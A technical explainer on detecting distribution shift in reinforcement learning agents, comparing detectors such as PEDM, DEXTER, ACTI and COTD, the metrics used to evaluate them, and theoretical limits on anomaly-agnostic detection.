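# Detecting distribution shift in learned agents without features tied to known anomalies

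## Distribution shift in a trained agent and how its detection is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding good results. The training covers a limited range of conditions, usually in a simulator. Distribution shift occurs when the agent later operates under different conditions, such as a failed sensor, a weakened motor or an icy road. An ordinary trained agent has no way to detect the change, so it keeps choosing actions as before, and its performance may drop a little or collapse.

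In out-of-distribution detection, a second program runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when it detects distribution shift, so that a person or a safe fallback controller can take over. Because nobody can list in advance every way a machine might go wrong, many detectors are trained only on normal runs, which are recorded episodes of the agent in its training conditions.

### The loop between agent and environment

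The standard small example is CartPole, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. At each time step, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Its policy, the rule produced by training, uses these numbers to choose an action, which is a push to the left or right. The simulator then computes the next state of the cart and pole, the agent gets a point if the pole is still up, and the loop repeats. An episode runs from reset until the pole falls or time runs out.

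Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained a CartPole policy that scored 500 points per episode in the unaltered task. They then changed the task at a random moment during the episode. In some runs they corrupted a sensor, for instance by multiplying its reading by three or clamping it to zero. In others they changed the physics by adding a wind that cancelled some pushes and strengthened others, or by altering gravity or the pole's length or mass. The average score fell to between 424 and 448 with the corrupted sensors and to between 405 and 412 with the altered physics. The losses were modest because Danesh and Fern deliberately avoided changes that topple the pole at once, since a detector is useful only if it raises an alarm before the pole falls.

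These changes are anomalies, meaning changes to the agent's observations, actions or environment that were absent from training. An anomaly's onset is the time step at which it begins.

An agent's actions partly determine its later inputs, whereas an image classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on the next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore treats detecting unfamiliar inputs for agents as a different problem from detecting them for classifiers, which already has a large literature. Suppose the angle sensor in a cart-pole task starts to report three times the true tilt. The policy overcorrects, and the cart moves in ways it never moved in training. Soon the position and speed readings look unusual too, although those sensors work perfectly.

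The control loop can also hide a fault. If the cart has a slightly heavier pole, a good policy may compensate so well that every angle and speed stays within its usual range. Only the pole's response to a push has changed, and no single observation contains that information. For this reason, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes transitions rather than states alone. A transition consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows.

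### What can shift

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a list of possible sources from the loop itself. They write the joint probability of everything in one step (state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$, reward $r$) as a product:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

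Each factor has its own mechanism behind it, and each mechanism can change:

- **Initial state.** The distribution of states at reset changes. (After reset the state is a product of the other mechanisms, so $p(s)$ counts as a separate source only there.)
- **Observation mechanism.** The same state produces different readings.
- **Policy implementation.** The policy's parameters are the same, but something in how a computer runs them alters the choice of action: coarser numerical precision, the pruning of parts of the network, other hardware.
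- **Transition dynamics.** The same action in the same state leads somewhere else.
- **Reward mechanism.** The same transition earns a different reward.

Under this definition, unfamiliar data count as a shift only if a mechanism has changed. An agent that is still learning may reach new places because its behavior has changed, which is not a shift. Moving obstacles are not a shift either if they follow the same fixed rule as in training, but a change in that rule is. Noise on the actions is a borderline case. Wibowo and colleagues count it as a change in transition dynamics because $a$ denotes the action the policy chose, before any noise is applied.

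Most work on detection uses a coarser division, which *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) adapted from the literature on classifiers. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not the environment's dynamics. A semantic anomaly, such as altered gravity, changes the dynamics, the function $P(S' \mid S, A)$ that gives the probability of the next state. The term "semantic" comes from classification, where it refers to a shift in the labels; here the dynamics take the place of the labels. Both anomalies can occur at once. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is caught in a hailstorm, where ice blurs the camera images and makes the road slippery. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms for its own detector.

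For CartPole the two schemes line up like this:

| Source of the shift | A case in CartPole | Sensory or semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The pole starts at a steeper tilt | Neither |
| Observation mechanism | The angle sensor reads three times the true tilt | Sensory |
| Policy implementation | A compressed copy of the policy sometimes picks the other push | Neither |
| Transition dynamics | Stronger gravity, a longer pole, noise on the pushes | Semantic |
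| Reward mechanism | Points only while the cart is near the centre | Neither |

Three of the five sources fall outside the two-way division, and they differ in how much they matter to a detector. A detector cannot see a change of reward, because the policy no longer uses the reward after training and the cart moves exactly as before. A change in policy implementation alters the pattern of pushes, but each transition still follows the same physics because the pole responds to each push as before. Unusual starting states fit a category defined in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), "state-based" out-of-distribution execution, in which the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training. The paper contrasts this with "environment-based" execution, in which the transition function itself differs.

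The neat rows for sensory and semantic anomalies also depend on CartPole's simple state. When an agent uses cameras, the schemes can classify the same change differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives day turning to night as its example of a sensory shift and a change in tyre friction as its example of a semantic one. Wibowo and colleagues treat lighting as part of the state of the world. They assign lighting that is already different when an episode begins to the initial state, and lighting that changes during the episode to the transition dynamics. Only the camera's properties belong to the observation mechanism. Nightfall in the middle of a drive is therefore a sensory shift under the first scheme and a change in dynamics under the second. The schemes draw the line between state and observation in different places, which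 matters when interpreting a claim that a detector "handles sensory anomalies".

Shifts can cancel out in the observations a detector receives. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts 70% of its episodes on the left and 30% on the right, with a camera that reports the side correctly. The proportions then swap, and at the same time the camera starts reporting left as right and right as left. The camera still reports "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, so the distribution of initial observations stays the same even though two mechanisms have changed. A detector can detect the change only when the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

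### Noise with and without memory

An anomaly also has a shape in time, and this turns out to matter a great deal for which detectors catch it. Take a sensor whose readings are off by some error $Y_t$ at step $t$. If the sensor misreads at random, each error is a fresh draw, $Y_t = \varepsilon_t$, and knowing the last error is no help in guessing the next. This is independent noise. A smudge on a camera lens is different. It pushes the readings the same way for many steps in a row, so the error now depends on the error a moment ago:

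$$Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is again a fresh random draw, and $\phi$, which is between 0 and 1 in this example, sets how much of the previous error carries over. This noise is autocorrelated, and it reduces to independent noise when $\phi = 0$. Nasvytis and colleagues illustrate it with $\phi = 0.95$. At that value, about 60% of an error remains after ten steps, not counting what the new draws add.

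The average of ten independent errors has about 32% of the spread of a single error, because the errors largely cancel. When the errors are autocorrelated with $\phi = 0.95$, their average keeps about 92% of the spread. An agent that performs well with independent sensor errors may therefore do badly with autocorrelated ones, even if the individual errors are no larger.

Autocorrelated errors need not be larger than independent ones. Autocorrelation increases the spread of $Y_t$, but one can compensate by shrinking the fresh draws $\varepsilon_t$ (to about 31% of their former size for $\phi = 0.95$). Each reading then has exactly the same distribution as before, and only the correlation between readings changes. Nasvytis and colleagues take a similar approach in their tests, where noise is present from the start of the episode and only its correlation changes at onset. They also use a version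 in which each error depends on the one two steps back, $Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$. Neighbouring errors are then uncorrelated, so comparing each error with the one before it does not reveal the change.

Whether noise is autocorrelated does not determine whether an anomaly is sensory or semantic. Autocorrelated noise is a sensory anomaly when it is added to the observation and a semantic anomaly when it is added to the state before the physics acts on it.

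### Scores, thresholds and delay

A typical detector gives each time step an anomaly score, which is higher when the agent's recent behaviour looks stranger. Someone must then choose a threshold for raising an alarm. In the simplest arrangement, the alarm goes off at the first step whose score exceeds the threshold.

Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a detector's scores before choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomalous step scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector gives four normal steps the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and four anomalous steps 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50. The anomalous step at 0.25 scores higher than two of the normal steps, the one at 0.35 scores higher than three, and the other two score higher than all four. The anomalous step therefore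 scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

The choice of normal steps can make a detector look better than it is. Some scores rise during any episode, faulty or not, and this rise looks like detection if the normal steps all come from before the fault begins. Mittag and colleagues therefore take their normal steps from fault-free runs at the same time steps.

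The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, and it depends on the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.22 catches all four anomalous steps but raises a false alarm on two of the four normal ones. Raising the threshold to 0.42 removes the false alarms but misses two of the four anomalous steps. The rate also depends on whether one counts steps or episodes. If scores were independent from step to step, a false-positive rate of 1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in about 87% of normal 200-step episodes. Nasvytis and colleagues set their target at 1% of episodes, which is much stricter than 1% of steps. Mittag and colleagues report the rate per step, at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous steps.

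Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the anomaly and the first alarm. When an episode ends without an alarm, both papers record the largest possible delay, so the average combines late alarms with missed anomalies. In the tests of Mittag and colleagues, the anomaly begins at step 166 of 500, so a miss counts as a delay of 334 steps. An average of 167 could mean that the alarm always comes after 167 steps, or that it comes immediately in half the episodes and never in the rest.

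A high AUROC does not guarantee a short delay, because the AUROC compares scores with each other and not with the alarm threshold. Adding 0.30 to each anomalous score in the invented example makes those scores run from 0.55 to 0.80. They then all exceed every normal score in the example, so the AUROC is 1. But if the threshold is the highest score in a large separate set of normal runs, and one unusual step there reached 0.90, the alarm never goes off.

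Detectors with a high AUROC can also be slow in practice. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM, a detector that learns to predict the next state and scores the gap between prediction and outcome, on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In one test, the fault exaggerated every change of state from one step to the next. PEDM had the highest AUROC of eight detectors on this fault, 0.927, but it rarely gave a timely warning, with an average delay of 297 steps out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal runs, as in the invented case. A detector built on statistics of recent observations had an average delay of only 27 steps, but choosing by AUROC alone would have ruled it out because its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.899.

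Nasvytis and colleagues report an even starker contrast between AUROC and detection time. They multiplied the agent's actions by a constant and gave PEDM an alarm rule that adds up scores over time. In the severe version of this change on CartPole, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.94 and took 1.7 steps to raise the alarm. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves its tip to a target, the AUROC was 0.95, but the alarm took an average of 196.6 steps, close to the value of about 200 recorded for a miss.

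One plausible cause is again the threshold, which has to be high if scores vary widely in normal Reacher runs. Another is the metric. Nasvytis and colleagues count a change in scores in either direction after onset as detection, so they report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. A detector whose scores fall when something breaks, with a true AUROC of 0.05, therefore appears in their results as 0.95. But their alarm responds only to scores that are higher than usual, so such a detector would raise no alarm despite its excellent reported AUROC. The published figure is consistent with both explanations. Reporting the larger value also means that no result can be below 0.5, so figures just above 0.5 are weaker evidence of detection than usual.

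Delay is no better as a sole criterion, since a detector that constantly raises alarms has a delay of zero. In one LunarLander test, the fault occurred only when the agent fired its main engine. The fastest of the eight detectors, which kept a running total of deviations from normal, took 146 steps on average to raise its alarm, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

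## What it means for a detector not to depend on known anomalies

Nasvytis and colleagues call their detector, DEXTER, "anomaly agnostic". It describes the agent's last ten observations with a large set of general statistics. They made the set as diverse as they could, hoping to catch as many anomalies as possible, rather than picking features that suit one anomaly, such as autocorrelations for autocorrelated noise. The set still includes autocorrelations as one of many families of statistics.

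"Anomaly-agnostic" can mean at least four different things, and a detector may satisfy some of them and fail the others.

### Fitting, features, settings and tests

A detector is usually said not to depend on known anomalies if it learns only from normal runs. But a known anomaly can still guide the choice of features. For example, a detector whose only feature is the correlation between each reading and the one before can learn the normal range of that correlation without any anomalous data, yet its designer plainly had autocorrelated noise in mind. The definition should therefore also require that no feature was chosen because it responds to one particular change.

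Known anomalies can also influence a detector through its settings. A designer who tries five window lengths on faulty runs and keeps the best one has used those faults, even if the model never trained on them. The same is true of choosing the alarm threshold and, less obviously, the direction of the score. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, trained a model to assign probabilities to pictures of clothes, then used it to pick out handwritten digits. Low probability was supposed to indicate an anomaly, but the model usually gave the digits higher probabilities than the clothes, and the AUROC was 0.097. Reversing the score gives 0.903, but a designer who had not seen the digits would have no reason to reverse it. Reporting the larger of the two values hides this reliance on known anomalies.

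The last condition is that a detector should be tested on types of anomaly its designer did not know about, since success on familiar types may only show that the designer prepared for them. Wibowo and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's good performance under one kind of distribution shift does not show that it will perform well under another. In their experiments, the ranking of learning methods changed depending on which part of the loop shifted.

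DEXTER fully meets the fitting condition, and its alarm threshold comes only from held-out normal runs. Its features come from tsfresh, a general library for time series, so nobody selected them one by one for a fault. But Nasvytis and colleagues did not choose them in complete ignorance of anomalies. They introduced the detector specifically to catch anomalies that are correlated over time, and describing whole windows is a natural choice for that purpose.

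DEXTER meets the test condition least well. Nasvytis and colleagues designed the tests with autocorrelated noise alongside the detector. They also used older tests by Haider and colleagues, which predate DEXTER, but its designers knew about them. DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM, the prediction-based detector, on nearly all the new tests, while PEDM did better on most of the severe changes in the older ones.

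### What known anomalies buy, and what they cost

A detector that is not trained on known anomalies can be much worse at detecting them. Zhang and colleagues retrained their image model to give high probability to clothes and low probability to digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the model fit clothes almost as well as before. However, the test anomalies were also digits, so the experiment did not test whether the retraining helps detect other types of anomalies.

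Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, filled this gap with an experiment comparing two detectors. In one version, the normal data were 6,000 small pictures of tops. The baseline, Deep SVDD, is a neural network that maps normal pictures close to a central point and scores a new picture by its distance from that point. Deep SAD also trains on some known anomalies and pushes them away from the centre. Ye and colleagues gave it 600 pictures from one other class of clothing, such as shirts. They set each detector's threshold so that 5% of a separate set of tops raised a false alarm, then measured the share of each remaining class that each detector caught.

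| Class | Normal data only | With shirts | With sneakers | With both, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

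The baseline is poor at detecting anomalies that resemble normal data. It catches 9% of shirts, when random alarms at the same rate would catch 5%. Training on shirts fixes this and also improves detection of pullovers and coats, which look like shirts. But the share of boots caught falls from 92% to 29%, and the detector now misses almost all sneakers and trousers. The average across the eight classes absent from training hides these gains and losses, rising only from 38% to 40%.

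Sneakers are a much safer choice of training anomaly. They look nothing like tops, and training Deep SAD on them improves its detection of other footwear and bags with almost no loss elsewhere. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes in the scoring function, with uneven effects on everything else. But with HSC, a close relative of Deep SAD, training on sneakers reduced the share of trousers caught from 32% to 11%.

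The mixed column is the best argument for using known anomalies. Over the seven classes that remain unseen, the average rises from 35% to 66%. Trousers are the exception at 5%, so the detector flags them no more often than it flags tops. A team that had tested every class except trousers would have thought the detector worked well.

The pattern also appeared in recordings of radio signals. Training on one kind of narrowband interference raised detection of that kind from 3% to 99%, and of a similar kind from 2% to 93%, but detection of two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. None of these data come from agents, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a control task. Even so, testing an agent's detector only on the faults it was trained on probably won't show whether it has become worse at detecting others.

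### Why no fixed set of features catches every shift

Training on normal data alone avoids that bias, but it does not enable a detector to catch every kind of anomaly. Suppose a detector receives four sensor readings at a time. In normal operation, two are high (+1) and two are low (−1), and all six possible orders are equally common. A fault then makes the readings always alternate between high and low. The mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum are the same in every window, before and after the fault. A detector that uses only these four features therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however much normal data it is trained on.

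A fifth feature, the number of switches between high and low, would detect this fault, because normal windows have one, two or three switches equally often, while windows with the fault always have three. But all five features would miss a different fault that makes every window start high. The possible orders would then be ++−−, +−−+ and +−+−, which have one, two and three switches, the same mix as in normal windows.

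Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $P$ be the distribution of normal inputs $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the detector's score. The detector may even know $P$ perfectly. Their one assumption is that, for a non-negligible share of the scores, knowing the score does not settle which input produced it. One can then split the normal distribution into two factors and alter only the second:

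$$p(x) = p(\phi)\,p(x \mid \phi), \qquad q(x) = p(\phi)\,q(x \mid \phi)$$

The new distribution $Q$ moves probability between inputs that have the same score. The inputs change but the distribution of their scores does not, so any alarm rule based on $\phi$ flags inputs from $Q$ exactly as often as normal ones. The theorem is about decisions on a single input, but it also applies to adding up scores over time, because $x$ can stand for a whole episode and $\phi$ for the highest running total in it.

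A detector that gives every input its own score violates the assumption but still faces a trade-off. Suppose the four-reading example has six possible faults, each of which freezes the readings in one of the six orders. A detector that scores each window separately cannot distinguish an equal mix of these faults from normal operation, so its AUROC averaged over the six faults must be 0.5, whatever scores it uses. If it does better than 0.5 on one fault, it must do worse than 0.5 on at least one other. For example, scoring windows by the number of switches gives an AUROC of 0.83 on each of the two alternating orders, 0.5 on each of two others and 0.17 on each of the last two.

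One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is closer to a real weakness in DEXTER. They draw two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and flip the sign of the second whenever the signs differ. Each number still has the same distribution, and so does the pair's distance from the origin, but the two numbers now always have the same sign. DEXTER computes its statistics separately for each dimension of the observation and averages the scores. If two sensors' independent errors became correlated in this way, the errors in each dimension would look the same as before. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noise correlated across dimensions, and leave features that span several dimensions to future work.

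### How much one has to assume

In all these examples, the shift produces inputs that also occur in normal operation. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to examine whether detection becomes possible when normal and anomalous inputs never coincide, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis. Detection is learnable for a family of distribution pairs, each with one normal and one anomalous distribution, if some algorithm approaches the best achievable performance as its normal sample grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair in the family, at a common rate.

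When the family contains all pairs of normal and anomalous distributions, detection is not learnable if normal and anomalous inputs overlap. Without overlap, learnability depends on the inputs and the models. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable in this setting if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. CartPole fails that condition in the mathematical idealisation because its positions and speeds are continuous. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

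Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and then found ways around it. They dropped the requirement of a common rate, which let the amount of data needed depend on the distribution, and they put no restriction on the kind of model. Separation alone was still not enough, because any finite set of normal samples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and these pairs can differ on whether an unsampled point is normal.

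If every anomalous input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every normal one, a detector can accept any point within $\tau$ of a recorded normal point and reject all others. This rule never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the recorded data cover more of the normal inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtained positive results when the normal and anomalous distributions do not overlap and the density of either one is sufficiently smooth.

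The gap can require an enormous amount of data. Suppose τ is a tenth of each reading's normal range and the normal data fill the whole range. Dividing each reading into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells for CartPole's four readings, but $10^{40}$ for a window of ten observations. Real trajectories occupy far fewer cells because physics links each observation to the next. Still, few designers would compare raw windows this way. They compute features, which change which windows are close together, and then rely on a gap between the feature values.

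The choice of how to represent the data matters even with unlimited data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) showed that even a perfect model of the probability density of normal data depends on hidden assumptions, because density changes with the representation. Suppose a cart's speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that no value looks stranger than another. If we record the square of the speed instead, the density at a speed of 0.9 is only a ninth of that at 0.1. A detector that flags low density now treats fast motion as strange, even though the cart's behavior hasn't changed.

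Using a broad set of features therefore still involves an assumption about which shifts will occur, namely that they will change at least one feature by enough to stand out. Adding features makes a shift more likely to change one of them, but can make that change harder to detect. Suppose that a score adds the squares of $K$ independent features, each with a standard normal distribution in normal runs. A fault that moves one feature by three standard deviations raises the expected score by 9, while the score's standard deviation in normal runs is $\sqrt{2K}$. The rise is 6.4 of the score's standard deviations with one feature but only 0.64 with 100 features, which would be easy to miss in a single window.

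The argument for using a broad set of features is that real faults are rarely as contrived as the ones in the proofs. A shift that escapes a large feature set has to change the agent's behaviour while preserving many unrelated statistics, which a broken part is unlikely to do. A stuck sensor, for example, changes the spread of its readings, the number of peaks and the frequency spectrum at once. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly consider it plausible, though unproven, that practical detectors do better than the theory suggests because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst cases lack. The argument applies only to accidental faults, because an attacker who knows the features can search for a disturbance that leaves them unchanged.

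## Detectors that watch one-step prediction errors

Prediction-error detectors such as PEDM don't depend on known anomalies, but they rely on a single signal. They learn from normal runs and measure only how far each new state is from the predicted one. This approach is based on the assumption that a fault will make the next state harder to predict, and many faults do. For example, the pole in CartPole falls faster than the model predicts if gravity doubles, and a sensor's reading jumps by more than any push could cause if the sensor slips.

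### How PEDM scores a transition

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEDM (Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model), which later papers often use as the baseline to outperform.

PEDM fits several neural networks to transitions from normal runs, each on a different random resample of the data. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state from the current state and action. Some transitions are harder to predict than others. A simulated spacecraft in free fall follows simple physics, but at touchdown a tiny difference in angle can change which way it bounces. A network can learn a narrow distribution for free fall and a wide one for touchdowns, so that an unusual bounce does not automatically get a high score.

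During a new run, every network draws several samples of the next state from its distribution. Once the actual next state arrives, PEDM finds the sample closest to it. With $M$ networks and $K$ samples from each, the score in Mittag and colleagues' notation is

$$z_t = \min_{m \le M,\; k \le K} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \sim p_{\theta_m}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

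Here $\hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ is the $k$-th sample from network $m$, and $\theta_m$ is that network's parameter vector. Suppose the state is just the cart's speed, and the six samples are 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.25. If the actual speed is 0.20, the nearest sample is 0.01 away and the score is 0.0001. If the actual speed is 0.40, the nearest sample is 0.15 away and the score is 0.0225, 225 times higher.

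Because the score takes the minimum, one sample close to the actual outcome is enough to keep it low. This reduces false alarms when a normal transition has several possible outcomes, but it can also hide an anomaly. If the agent enters a region that the training data barely covered, the networks' distributions may become so wide or so different from each other that some sample lands near almost any outcome, and the score can stay low.

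The formula also sums squared errors across all the state variables, so the result depends on their units. In CartPole, the pole's angle stays within about 0.2 radians before the episode ends, while the speeds can be several times larger. Without rescaling, a 10% error in a speed can outweigh a 50% error in the angle.

PEDM's ensemble and sampling may add little to its detection accuracy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* compared PEDM with a single network that makes one prediction per step. The tests covered six simulated tasks, from a two-link pendulum to a walking humanoid, and four faults: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.917 and the single network's was 0.911, but PEDM typically took about 222 microseconds to score a transition,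 compared with 0.6 for the single network.

How a detector processes the errors made a bigger difference. The paper's own detector, ACTI, compares each score with its usual value at the same time step in normal runs, then averages the deviations over the last 20 steps. At medium severity, this averaging raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 compared with using single steps, but delayed detection by about four more steps. PEDM doesn't average, so much of ACTI's overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM may come from the averaging.

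ACTI has a second network that predicts each transition backwards, from the later state to the earlier one. A version without this network had nearly the same AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and the ACTI paper recommends that version.

### An ordinary state after the wrong action

A model that receives the action can detect a next state that is ordinary in itself but wrong for the action taken. Suppose a cart without a pole starts at rest, and a policy pushes it left or right at random with equal probability. A push to the right adds 0.2 metres per second to its speed, and a push to the left subtracts the same amount. If someone then swaps the motor's wires, every command has the opposite effect, but the speeds still go up and down at random with the same probabilities as before. No statistic of the observations can reveal the fault. But a model that predicts the next speed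 from the current speed and the command is now wrong by 0.4 metres per second at every step.

This example exaggerates the advantage because few trained policies act at random. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a model can learn what happens next from the state alone. The ACTI paper tested this by removing the action from its networks' inputs. Including the action raised the AUROC by only 0.010, though it also made alarms come about six steps earlier. The policies were nearly deterministic, with 5% random actions in the discrete-action tasks. The paper suggests that the action would matter more if policies were more random, but it did not test such policies.

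The detector also needs a record of the action that the policy commanded. In the stuck-actuator tests, the log contained this action while the simulator executed a different one, and the mismatch between the command and the outcome was the evidence of a fault. If the log had contained the executed action, each transition would have followed the usual physics and the prediction could have been accurate.

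### Uncertainty as a signal

In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed what Nasvytis and colleagues describe as the first practical out-of-distribution detector for reinforcement learning. It does not check predictions against outcomes. Its signal is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. (Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data one collects.)

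Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty by running the same network many times on the same input, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and measuring how much the outputs vary. The outputs tend to vary more where the network had little training data. One version of UBOOD, a detector by Sedlmeier and colleagues, applies this method to the agent's estimates of future reward.

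Such a detector can flag an unfamiliar state, but it cannot directly detect that a familiar state followed from the wrong cause. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* tested UBOOD on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The AUROC was 0.877 for distinguishing rarely visited, unpredictable states from common ones, but 0.376, worse than chance, for detecting changes in motor strength.

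Several networks can also learn different weaknesses from the training data. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three uncertainty methods on tasks with altered physics or corrupted images. Ensembles detected the changes best, and their performance varied less from task to task.

An ensemble that predicts the next state can supply this kind of score too. If network $m$ predicts $\hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1}$ and the average prediction is $\bar{s}_{t+1}$, the ensemble disagreement is

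$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1}\right\rVert_2^2$$

The actual next state does not appear in this formula. If gravity changes while the cart and pole are in a familiar position, all the networks make nearly the same wrong prediction at the first step. PEDM's score goes up immediately, but the disagreement stays low until the changed physics moves the agent into unfamiliar states. In an unfamiliar region, the networks can disagree widely while PEDM's score stays low because one of its samples happens to be close to the actual next state. In the ACTI paper's tests, disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.864 and took 27 steps to raise an alarm, about twice as long as PEDM.

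### Prediction with a memory

Before PEDM, Danesh and Fern built a prediction-error detector called RIQN, short for recurrent implicit quantile network. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries information forward from earlier states, so its prediction can depend on the whole episode so far. It represents uncertainty through quantiles. Given 0.9 as an extra input, for example, it outputs a value that the next reading should stay below 90% of the time. Feeding in random numbers between 0 and 1 therefore produces samples of the next reading without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

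RIQN can predict several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as if it were a real reading. Its anomaly score is the difference between the predicted and actual states. A small change in the physics can build up over several steps into a clear error, but so can ordinary mistakes in the model.

According to Nasvytis and colleagues' summary of Haider and colleagues' results, PEDM and RIQN tied on Danesh and Fern's tests, but RIQN did much worse on new tests with altered physics. This may be because RIQN predicts from states without the action. However, the action had only a small effect in the ACTI tests, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

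### A guaranteed detection rate

None of the detectors described so far comes with a guarantee that it will catch a given share of anomalies. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* claims such a guarantee for its detector, COTD.

COTD uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each has an encoder, which compresses the next state into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the next state from a sample drawn from that distribution. Both also receive the previous state. The autoencoders train on normal runs, so they should reconstruct common transitions well and rare ones badly. They do not receive the action, so they learn the transitions that the agent's policy usually produces.

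The alarm rule uses a method called conformal prediction, which compares a new score with a sorted list of scores from known cases:

1. Run the agent for $M$ normal steps and record all five reconstruction errors at each step.
2. Sort the $5M$ errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a small number $\delta$, and set the threshold at position $\delta \times 5M$ in the list.
4. In a new run, raise an alarm if none of the five errors falls below the threshold.

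With $\delta = 0.05$, only about 5% of normal errors lie below the threshold. The COTD paper states that this guarantees a detection rate of $1 - \delta$, or 95%. The guarantee also requires anomalous errors to be at least as large as normal ones, which cannot be checked from the list because it contains only normal errors. A fault that makes transitions easier to predict, such as a jittery sensor becoming unnaturally steady, would violate this assumption.

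Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak, because a detector can meet it by flagging almost every step. For example, if a detector has one network and an anomaly leaves the distribution of errors unchanged, the detector flags 95% of anomalous steps, as guaranteed, but also 95% of normal steps.

Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes anomalies harder to detect. If the errors were independent, the share of normal steps that raise an alarm would fall to $0.95^5$, or about 77%. But if each network misses 5% of the anomalous steps and they all miss different ones, the combined rule misses 25%. Under the assumption about error sizes, the guaranteed detection rate for $N$ networks is therefore only $1 - N\delta$, unless one also assumes something about how their errors are related. The COTD paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection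 rate brings a high false-positive rate, and presents the ensemble as a remedy.

Conformal prediction is more commonly used to control false alarms. If the threshold is set at the 95th percentile of the recorded normal errors, about 5% of new normal cases will exceed it, provided that they are exchangeable with the recorded ones. This guarantee requires no assumptions about anomalies, but it may not hold for agents, because consecutive steps of an episode depend on each other and are not exchangeable.

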